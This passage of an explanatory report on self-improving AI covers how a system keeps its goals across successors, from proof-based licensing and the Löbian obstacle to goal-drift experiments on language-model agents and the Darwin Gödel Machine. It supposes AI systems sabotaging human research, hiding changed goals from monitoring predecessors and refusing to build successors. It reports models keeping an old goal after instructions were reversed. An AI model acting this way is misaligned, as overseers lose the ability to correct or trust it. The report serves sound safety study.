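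Most lines would face both kinds of risk. If s is the risk from a shared cause and r is the separate risk that each step adds, the chance of success is

(1 − s)(1 − r)ⁿ.

With s at 1% and r at one in a billion, the chance of success is still about 99% after ten steps, but only 36% after a billion. In a long enough line, r matters more than s, however small r is. Yudkowsky's post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* sets this standard: no significant part of the chance of failure should be independent for each self-modification. Agents that build a successor only with a proof come close to this. If their theory is sound and their model of the hardware is right, every step they approve succeeds, so nearly all the risk lies in those two assumptions.

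Testing each successor before it starts running also reduces the risk. If the test catches nine faults in ten, a 1% risk per step becomes 0.1%, and confidence after ten steps rises from 90% to 99%. The benefit is smaller if the test tends to miss the same faults as the builder, which is likely if the builder wrote the test.

A check can also restore lost confidence. *All of Benya's Comments + Replies*, a page of LessWrong comments by Fallenstein, who posts as Benya, includes a suggestion from another commenter, Luke_A_Somers, that agents trust a claim less the longer the chain it has come through and ask for a fresh proof every N steps or so. In the line of 100 generations, the agents could compare the current goal with the original after every tenth step. Each comparison would have about a 10% chance of finding a fault, in which case they would return to the last approved version and repeat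 ten steps of work. Confidence would never fall below 90% for long. However, this works only if the comparison is reliable and a faulty agent cannot prevent it.

### Billions of small changes

In *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, an interview by Muehlhauser (2013) for MIRI, Fallenstein argued from long lines like those in the table. An AI system that keeps improving itself might go through billions of rewrites. A risk below one in 100 billion per rewrite would be enough to give it a 99% chance of still having the same goals at the end.

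Testing can't realistically establish a risk that low. To be 95% confident of it from tests alone, designers would need about 300 billion trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble the situations that matter, and Fallenstein points out that they can't. An early rewrite must still have the intended results after the system has become superintelligent and spread through the solar system, and nobody can simulate those conditions beforehand. Fallenstein concludes that formally verified proof is the only known way to reach the necessary confidence.

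The proof would cover how the program behaves on an ideal computer. Designers would use error correction and ordinary probability to deal with accidents such as a cosmic ray hitting a transistor. Fallenstein expects a system to prove theorems about all its parts, but not always that they will succeed. For example, the system can recover from an image-recognition program's mistakes, so it might prove only that the program always finishes within a certain number of steps. The code that checks whether future rewrites keep the goal would need much stronger guarantees.

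Muehlhauser objected that formal verification scales badly and takes a lot of human labor. Fallenstein replied that future AI systems could do the work, and the progress Amin describes makes this more plausible than it was in 2013. But somebody still has to write the specification, and a proof that a program meets the wrong specification gives no assurance about the goal.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, had suggested using martingales instead. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as the money of a gambler who plays only fair games. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, however many games she plays. If designers could balance goal drift in the same way, so that the chance of a step toward failure was always offset by the chance of a step back, the total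 risk would have a limit that didn't depend on the number of steps.

Fallenstein accepts that this would allow slightly larger risks at some steps, but thinks most steps would still need extremely high confidence. It's also unclear what would cause the steps back. An agent whose goal has changed usually has a reason to protect the new one, so the correction would have to come from people or from an earlier version still in control.

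Fallenstein and Steinhardt continued the argument in autumn 2013, in the comments on Muehlhauser's LessWrong post *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*. Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine being a whole-brain emulation, a person's mind running as software, that tries to become superintelligent through billions of mostly small changes to itself. Fallenstein expected that an emulation relying on careful human reasoning would either end up broken or with very different values, or realize that it couldn't be confident enough and give up on making so many changes. Fallenstein knew of no way to make most of those changes safely other than with formally verified proofs.

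Steinhardt thought that considering concrete programs made the case for studying Löb's theorem look doubtful. An AI system chooses its own modifications, so it can choose ones that are easy to analyze. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and work out which groups could follow which. A computer can check every path through such a finite system. Steinhardt noted that engineers already use these methods successfully on fairly complex systems.

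Fallenstein replied that these methods examine a particular program in detail, while the first agent in a long line can't examine the millionth, which will use design principles the first doesn't understand. The first agent has to argue that the millionth is safe because a safe agent built it, and so on back to the start. The Löbian obstacle applies to this argument because it relies on every agent's reasoning being correct.

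This is a good reply if there are going to be a million generations, but the emulation that gives up on a billion small changes could still make ten large ones.

### Tens of large changes

Christiano argues in an essay on Arbital that only ten or so changes may matter. If each one makes a system 30% more efficient, ten make it about 13.8 times as efficient (1.3¹⁰), and twenty make it about 190 times as efficient. By then the system is so much better at designing AI that the early work is obsolete, and it can solve the problem of further changes with much better tools than its builders had.

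A system could install its small improvements in batches. If it waited until a batch would make it 30% faster, it would never run at less than 1/1.3, or 77%, of the speed it could have had. One thorough round of testing can then cover every change in the batch, although batching doesn't itself remove the faults in those changes. Christiano also expects the faults in related changes to be highly correlated. Ordinary software combines many small features, and although it often fails, it fails less often than it would if each feature added an independent risk.

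For 99% confidence after ten steps, the risk at each step can be as high as one in 1,000. Christiano thinks normal testing can provide fairly high confidence here, partly because the most worrying faults are very specific. They leave the program behaving almost exactly as intended, but change its goal and give it a reason to hide the change. Previous versions can also monitor their successors. If a change is only a small improvement, the old version should be able to follow the new one's arguments and judge its results.

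Christiano's more basic argument is that deciding whether to build a successor is an ordinary estimation problem. An agent that shares its designers' values and estimates things as well as they do can also estimate how good the world would be if it built a particular successor. If the agent is well calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of the things it considers 90% likely turn out to be true, it won't systematically overrate or underrate its successors. It will then balance reliability against speed as its designers would want.

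On this view, a successor doesn't have to reach any fixed level of assurance. Suppose a new design would raise an agent's output by 30% but has a 2% chance of losing everything. Building it multiplies the expected output by 1.3 × 0.98, or 1.274. If a test that uses up 1% of the output would cut the risk to 0.5%, the multiplier becomes 1.3 × 0.99 × 0.995, or about 1.281, so the agent should run the test first. If the test used up 5%, the agent should skip it. A proof that cut the risk to 0.5% would be worth exactly as much as the test. This is why Christiano thinks licensing techniques help only if they improve an agent's predictions, and a rule that forbids building without a proof doesn't make those predictions more accurate.

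The weak point is the assumption that the agent is well calibrated. An agent can show good calibration on thousands of everyday forecasts and still badly misjudge a rare disaster, because it has no record of similar cases to learn from. The optimizer's curse makes this worse if the agent picks the best-looking of many designs. Christiano's small number of steps still limits the growing losses that Tětek and colleagues found in slightly imperfect agents. In their example with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss is only about 0.026 at the tenth step.

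Commenters on Christiano's essay raised another possibility, that a system might become very good at computer science before it became a good general reasoner. It could then redesign itself without judging the risks well. Christiano accepted that abilities might develop unevenly but thought this gap unlikely. He argued that a system that understood why its designs worked so well should also be able to work out why they pursued the right goals, especially with people available to explain it.

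### What the first agent has to be like

*Trustworthy automated philosophy?* (2014), Fallenstein's reply to Christiano's essay, concedes a good deal. Fallenstein now thought the best plan might be to build an agent about as good as people at mathematical philosophy, let it improve itself tens of times, and have the resulting agent design a framework reliable enough for unlimited self-improvement. The early versions would keep running and watch for signs that a successor was reasoning badly or planning to deceive them. If they found a fault, they could shut the successor down and fix it, so their foresight wouldn't have to be perfect.

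Fallenstein added a condition that Christiano hadn't mentioned, which is that the first agent needs a clean design its makers understand. Otherwise, nobody could be confident that the monitors were looking in the right places. Fallenstein also doubted that tens of monitored steps could cover an entire intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems design ever better AI systems.

That moved the dispute from the number of steps to the first agent. Its makers would need to know that it pursues the goal they gave it, and that its reasoning will remain reliable on problems unlike any they have tested it on. Fallenstein was more worried about the reasoning, and reported that Yudkowsky was more worried about the goal.

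Yudkowsky proposed a test in which an agent would prove fifty interesting theorems and top mathematicians would spend a month reviewing the proofs. If they judged the proofs correct and insightful, he would expect the agent to keep its goals through an intelligence explosion, whether or not they were the goals people wanted. Fallenstein objected that proving theorems doesn't exercise every kind of reasoning the agent would need. For instance, it might have to reinterpret its goal after discovering that its picture of the world was wrong, or stop treating itself as separate from its environment. According to Fallenstein, Yudkowsky's view shifted significantly in response.

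People also face problems nobody has tested them on, and usually cope, but Fallenstein thinks this may be because natural selection favored robust minds, so it doesn't show that every intelligent system would cope as well. In the comments, Christiano saw these problems as part of predicting the world well and expected the usual techniques to handle them. Fallenstein's objection still seems right about the test itself, since even an excellent record in mathematics is little evidence of how an agent will reinterpret its goal.

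### Keeping the top level fixed

Designers could avoid some of the compounding risk by keeping one part of the system fixed and having it approve every change to the rest. If this part never approves a bad change as long as its own design is correct, then every approval depends on the same design. Designers who are 99% sure that the design is correct can be 99% sure that no bad change will be approved, whether the system goes through ten changes or a billion.

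Fallenstein gives a working example, the Milawa theorem prover. It starts with a small proof verifier. A user can replace this verifier with a more powerful one by proving that the new one accepts a theorem only if the old one would have accepted it on some input. The user can then replace the new verifier in the same way. The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise, because the code that carries out the replacements never changes and none of the proofs has to establish anything about it.

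Fallenstein thought an arrangement like this could probably work for a system that helps programmers with low-level tasks, as long as only people could change the protected part. It would be a poor fit for an AI system that acts in the world, because such a system could build another machine without the protected part. A separate rule for internal changes has the same problem.

The idea came up again in 2024 in the comments on Demski's *Seeking Collaborators*, where one commenter wondered whether the Löbian obstacle made the research harder than necessary. The commenter preferred to study systems with a fixed top level in the learning algorithm and a very powerful AI underneath. Demski, who had by then shifted his focus from proofs to probabilities, wanted to prove safety properties of the overall system rather than prove each action safe. He was also more optimistic about safety standards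 that researchers could agree on and that regulation might bring into commercial AI.

Demski then asked how anyone would become confident that such a system wasn't fully self-improving. The commenter suggested looking for arguments about what the learning process converges to. Demski replied that interesting learning systems take too long to converge for this to help. If people don't know what algorithm a system has learned, they can't rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. The commenter thought that good enough guarantees would show that any such agents were contained, but doubted that people could work out within two decades how to train a system with those guarantees.

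Demski's objection is serious for systems that learn. Even if the top level never changes, it provides 99% confidence only if every important change has to go through it. An agent that arises inside the learned part could change the system's behavior without changing the top level.

### Would an AI refuse to improve itself?

The agents discussed so far want to build successors but lack assurance. Salib argues that this lack of assurance makes AI systems less likely to improve themselves than most accounts of AI risk assume. If an AI can't make a stronger successor share its goals, the successor threatens it for the same reasons that a superhuman AI threatens people, so an AI that understands this should decline to build one.

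Whether an agent declines to build a successor depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, recognize the risk from a stronger system, and align a stronger system with its own goals.

| Order of arrival | What the AI does | When this order would be likely |
|---|---|---|
| Risk, improvement, alignment | Waits until it can do all three | Alignment is the hardest |
| Risk, alignment, improvement | Waits until it can do all three | Alignment is easier than improvement |
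| Improvement, risk, alignment | Improves for a while, then pauses | Improvement needs little awareness of goals |
| Improvement, alignment, risk | Improves without pausing | Alignment happens without deliberate effort |
| Alignment, risk, improvement | Improves as soon as it can | Alignment is the easiest |
| Alignment, improvement, risk | Improves as soon as it can | Alignment is easier than improvement and happens without deliberate effort |

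Salib considers the order in the first row by far the most likely, because each capability seems to require the one before it. An AI that improves itself on purpose has to understand that it has goals and that a better system might pursue different ones, which is enough to recognize the risk. Building a capable, aligned system requires the ability to build a capable one. Human abilities follow the same order. Most people can understand the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

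In the four orders where alignment arrives before one of the other capabilities, an AI could improve itself with little danger to its goals. But Salib argues that these orders are likely only if alignment is fairly easy, in which case people would probably manage it too. Salib worries most about an exception, a narrow system that is superb at AI research but unaware of its own goals. Such a system could keep improving AI without recognizing a reason to stop.

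Salib predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI systems reach roughly human ability, at least if the decision is left to the systems. As evidence, Salib notes that GPT-4 could explain the risk but was not yet very good at machine learning research. Later systems are much better at it, and progress hasn't leveled off. This doesn't refute the prediction, because people have been driving the progress, and Salib allows that they might continue against an AI's wishes.

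An AI can have good reason to build a successor even if it knows the successor might have the wrong goal. Suppose a successor with the right goal would achieve ten times as much as the present AI, and one with the wrong goal would achieve nothing the AI wants. If this is the AI's only chance to build one, it does better on average by building whenever the chance of the right goal is above 10%. An AI that already has a 90% chance of achieving an all-or-nothing goal should be far more cautious. If a successor with the right goal would raise this chance to 99%, the AI should build it only if it is at least 91% sure that the successor will have that goal. Salib's argument is therefore much stronger for an AI that has a lot to lose, or one that can wait until it has solved alignment, which an AI can't do if it expects people to shut it down soon.

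Competition could push an AI to take the risk, as it does with human developers. Salib thinks AI systems might cope with this pressure better than people, because they could show one another their code or recognize that they are exact copies. They might also sabotage human research that would produce stronger systems.

In the discussion of Salib's shorter version on the Alignment Forum, a commenter objected that many improvements don't put a new agent in charge. An AI could learn more about the world, get faster processors, run more copies of itself or train narrow systems for particular tasks. A second commenter pointed out that people already improve themselves with medication and practice, and that an uploaded mind could add a calculator or a search engine without changing its core algorithms. Such additions might make it clever enough to prove that deeper changes were safe. A third suggested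 that an AI could limit the danger from copies by deleting each one when it finished its task and barring copies from making more.

Salib agreed that some improvements are less risky but expected them to be less transformative. Even a large enough change in speed might matter, since a mind running many times faster would face different trade-offs and might come to pursue different things. Still, the objection weakens the prediction of a long pause, because an AI that refuses to build a successor could shorten the pause by using the safer improvements to get better at alignment.

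The same objection applies to an earlier model by the economist Joshua Gans, from 2017 or before. As Salib describes it, Gans's model assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating narrower systems that specialize in gaining power, and that it can't align them. An AI in this position has good reason not to improve itself. But the first assumption fails if the AI can improve by buying faster processors, and Salib considers both assumptions highly debatable.

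Someone in the forum discussion also suggested that an AI could change itself a little at a time, check the results and restore a backup if its goals had shifted. Salib replied that the changed AI would want to keep its new goals and so wouldn't restore the backup. That holds if the AI has overwritten itself. But if the old version keeps running and controls the off switch, as in Christiano's plan, it can restore the backup, provided it notices the change while it can still stop the new version.

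## What each property requires of self-improving AI systems

An old version of an AI system can restore a backup only if it notices that the new version's goal has changed. The register agent could check this by reading a line of code. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which learn their behavior from examples, and their goals are much harder to determine.

A successor keeps its predecessor's goal if:

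- the building process passes the goal on, which copying a file does reliably but retraining a network may not;
- the goal keeps its meaning when other parts of the system change, unlike the text "sum 8, product 12" after a switch to base 13;
- any words in the goal that refer to its owner still pick out the right machine or line of machines;
- the goal still decides what the successor does under pressure and in situations its builder never met.

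A predecessor can trust its successor if it has:

- something to examine, such as the successor's code or a record of its work;
- a standard of acceptance, such as a proof, an expected value or a test score;
- reasons to think that a successor that meets the standard will also do well when it acts in ways the predecessor didn't foresee.

A developer could retrain a network and happen to preserve its goal exactly, but have no way to find out. They could also prove that a chess program makes only legal moves without knowing whether it plays to win.

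### The premise that used to be easy

In the 2013 argument, A1 can establish the design premise, that A0 acts only on proofs of G, by reading A0's checking routine. The soundness premise is the only one it cannot establish. If A0 is a trained network, the design premise is also hard to establish, because A0 has no checking routine to read.

Suppose the successor is a network that takes the state of the two registers as input and outputs a pair of numbers. As Salib argues, its builder can inspect all of its billions of parameters and still not find the goal. The argument for a license then stops at line 5, which depends on the design premise, before Löb's theorem becomes a problem at line 6. A stronger theory therefore wouldn't help the builder.

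The soundness premise remains hard to establish for a network, which has no fixed list of axioms to check for soundness and sometimes reasons badly. Löb's theorem permanently limits what a consistent theory can prove, whereas better methods of studying networks might one day make their goals readable.

Developers usually give a language model a goal in plain words in the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before it starts work. Anyone can read this text and copy it into a successor, but the model might not pursue the goal.

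Researchers therefore look at what the model does. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a complex system as a rational agent with goals when that helps to predict its behavior. The paper makes no claims about what goes on inside the model. It also doesn't base its scores on the model's own account of its goals, which may be unfaithful, although the study found that models' stated goals matched their behavior.

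Behavioral tests can miss a changed goal unless they include a situation where that goal leads to different behavior. For example, they can miss the changed goal of the successor that counted only (2,6) as success.

### Drift in running agents

Arike and colleagues had four language models each manage a portfolio in a simulated stock market. The system prompt set the model's goal, which was either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The two goals called for different stocks. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model received news stories and emails that favored the other goal. For example, a model with the emissions goal might read that competitors more focused on profit were doing well. None of the messages contained a direct instruction to change its goal.

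The drift score compares each run under pressure with one without it. If a model puts 80% of its available money into the right stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The researchers averaged the scores over 20 pairs of runs.

With a prompt that simply stated the goal, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. A score of 0.93 means that the model put at most 7% of its money into the right stocks under pressure, which is close to abandoning the goal completely. An earlier version of the paper, *Technical Report* (2025), adds that a more emphatic prompt, which told the model to pursue its one goal and ignore the other, significantly reduced drift in all four models. All four drifted to some extent, but the best agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than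 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the hardest setting.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and an even more explicit prompt. They scored the portfolio a model held at each moment instead of its total investments, so their numbers aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Every model they tested except the older GPT-4o-mini showed practically no drift over 30 quarters.

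They then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Each new model received the original system prompt and the full record of GPT-4o-mini's actions, then managed the portfolio for ten more quarters under the same pressure. In a separate test, a model pursued profits for 15 quarters, then the researchers rewrote its system prompt to require low emissions instead. The "thinking" versions in the table write out their reasoning before they act.

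| Model | After taking over the drifting run | After the researchers reversed its own goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returns to the assigned goal | Adopts the new goal |
| GPT-5-mini | Returns to the assigned goal | Adopts the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Usually recognizes the goal but struggles to pursue it | Usually adopts the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Usually recognizes the goal but struggles to pursue it | Adopts the new goal |
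| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Continues the drift | Adopts the new goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Continues the drift | Keeps the old goal |

The takeover changed neither the models' parameters nor their instructions. A record of another model's bad decisions was enough to make some of them decide badly too, even though they had resisted 30 quarters of pressure on their own.

Some of what the researchers count as drift may be poor execution of the right goal. In another version of the experiment, the prompt called for low emissions until the fund passed a certain threshold, and for profits after that. GPT-4o-mini managed the fund for 32 quarters before the change and ten after it, and then a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the low-emission stocks they already held.

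Menon and colleagues call this drift because the prompt told the models to use the whole budget. But an agent that pursued profits but overlooked selling would behave the same way. GPT-5-mini kept perfectly to its goal after a takeover only when the prompt explicitly said that the budget included stocks it already held. The score, like the measure of misalignment that Tětek and colleagues used, doesn't distinguish a changed goal from bad choices.

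When the goals were reversed, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximizing profits after the prompt told them to cut emissions. They completely failed to follow the new prompt, but they preserved the goal they had pursued for 15 quarters. Whether that is desirable depends on whether the first goal was the right one, and Menon and colleagues point out that agents that resist drift may also resist correction.

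A model's success on a quick test of whether it follows its system prompt over a user's request is weak evidence that it will keep its goals. The researchers ran such a test with a system prompt that asked for profits, immediately followed by a user message that asked for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, although it had drifted in several other experiments. The Gemini models usually followed the user's message.

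The setting also matters. In a simulated emergency room, the researchers told the models to put insured patients first, then pressed them to put the sickest first. Every newer model except Qwen3-235B largely recovered after taking over a drifting run. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but they ran each emergency-room experiment only five times.

Both groups measured drift in running agents whose parameters stayed the same. A takeover is a little like a change of generation because the new agent inherits its predecessor's unfinished work, but developers could avoid this kind of drift by starting the new agent with a clean record. The experiments don't show what happens to a goal when one model trains the next. The models all date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

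### When one model trains another

Training can pass on more than its designers intend. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) had a model that preferred owls write lists of numbers, then trained a second model on those lists. The second model came to prefer owls too, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect depended on both models starting from the same base model, which would often be true of a system and its successor.

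*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data that had passed safety screening could still produce a misaligned model. A predecessor therefore can't verify its successor's goal just by checking the training data.

AI systems can also train other models to behave better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and assigned each one a single fault, such as deception or flattery, to reduce in another model. Each automated researcher searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and used the results to improve the method. The study used public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to judge whether a fix had worked.

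The best methods significantly reduced all ten faults the team studied. They also worked on a benchmark the automated researchers hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse. Anthropic's announcement, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), adds that the fixes didn't reduce the models' capabilities and mentions an earlier experiment in which Claude looked for ways to use weak models to teach stronger ones.

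This is closer to building a successor than the stock-trading experiments are, because one system changes another's parameters. But people chose the faults and the benchmarks, and the automated researchers weren't building their own replacements. A model that deceives less often on a benchmark has improved in one respect, but the benchmark doesn't show what the model is trying to achieve. Partly for safety, Chen and colleagues picked faults that are easy to measure. They cite an argument that automated research is more dangerous where only fallible human judgment can catch its errors. Checking whether a successor has the right goal depends on that kind of judgment.

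### Tests in place of proofs

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. This is the strictest standard for accepting changes of any well-known self-improving design. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible version was not possible until powerful language-model agents arrived. The recent systems named after the Gödel machine are feasible largely because they do not require such a proof.

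Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that proving a change to an AI system beneficial is impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions. A tool for running tests might seem bound to help a coding agent, for instance, but it could confuse an agent whose model works differently. Their system therefore tries each change and looks at the results. It starts with one coding agent, consisting of a language model and the code that runs it, and repeats these steps:

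1. The system picks a parent from its archive of agents, favoring those that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, then more if it does well enough.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

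After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on the SWE-bench benchmark, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on the Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

A new agent doesn't have to outscore its parent to join the archive. In the SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, so a rule that accepted only higher scores would have excluded them. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest working agent, the results were worse, because one bad change made later improvements harder.

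This leniency is acceptable because joining the archive gives an agent very little power. Each agent works under a strict time limit in a sandbox, which keeps it from affecting other systems. People monitor the changes, and the archive records where each one came from. A predecessor that hands over everything it controls and switches itself off needs to be stricter.

A benchmark score can also overstate an agent's ability. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that the system used to compare agents, but only 30.7% on the full benchmark. The first agent scored about the same on both, at 14.0% and 14.2%. The optimizer's curse probably explains part of the best agent's drop, since it was the best of many. Still, the improvement was real. The agent that evolved only on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score.

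Neither benchmark measures what an agent would do with more freedom or how it would treat the people who use it. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark misses properties such as safety, self-improvement could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next while the code becomes too complicated for people to follow. They found no sign of harmful behavior in their agents.

That is reassuring about these agents, but it is a weak test of goal preservation. The underlying language model never changed, so any goals it had learned in training were the same in the first agent and the last. The agents also couldn't change the procedure that chose parents and kept the archive. Zhang and colleagues hope that later versions will rewrite their own training programs, which could change the model's goals.

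Some other systems lack part of this protection. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* names two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, rates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. This is closer to the problem of tiling, because the rating depends partly on the agent's descendants. But it measures how productive they are, and they could become more productive while their goal drifted.

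### What developers can now prove

Proving properties of ordinary software has become far more practical. Researchers at Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. They started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes, and turned the property each test checks into a statement to prove.

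EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the exact scope. For each of 239 test programs, Claude proved a statement of this form:

*For every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.*

There are more than 2 to the power of 500,000,000 such inputs, too many to test. The proof covers them all without anyone having to predict which input will arrive. As the Vingean principle requires, it describes the program's behavior through a general statement about every input.

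The guarantee doesn't depend on Claude's own goals or reasoning, because a small program, the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq, checked every proof against the statement it was supposed to establish. The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise here, just as it doesn't when A0 shows A1 its proof before writing.

The guarantee applies only to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with a fixed amount of memory and a program that does one thing at a time. It doesn't rule out other bugs in the libraries, and a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers.

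In *The proof is in the spec*, a post from the company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain that a checked proof establishes only that a particular model meets a particular specification. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software toolkit into formal languages and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this a very good way to find bugs, but don't think it shows that the remaining code is correct. They argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make.

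For a self-improving system, developers could apply such proofs to the ordinary code around the network, such as the sandbox or the program that replaces one version with the next. They could also prove that a final check works, like the one on the numbers for the registers, and then they wouldn't need to know the network's goals. But no short program can calculate whether a medical policy will make people healthier in twenty years.
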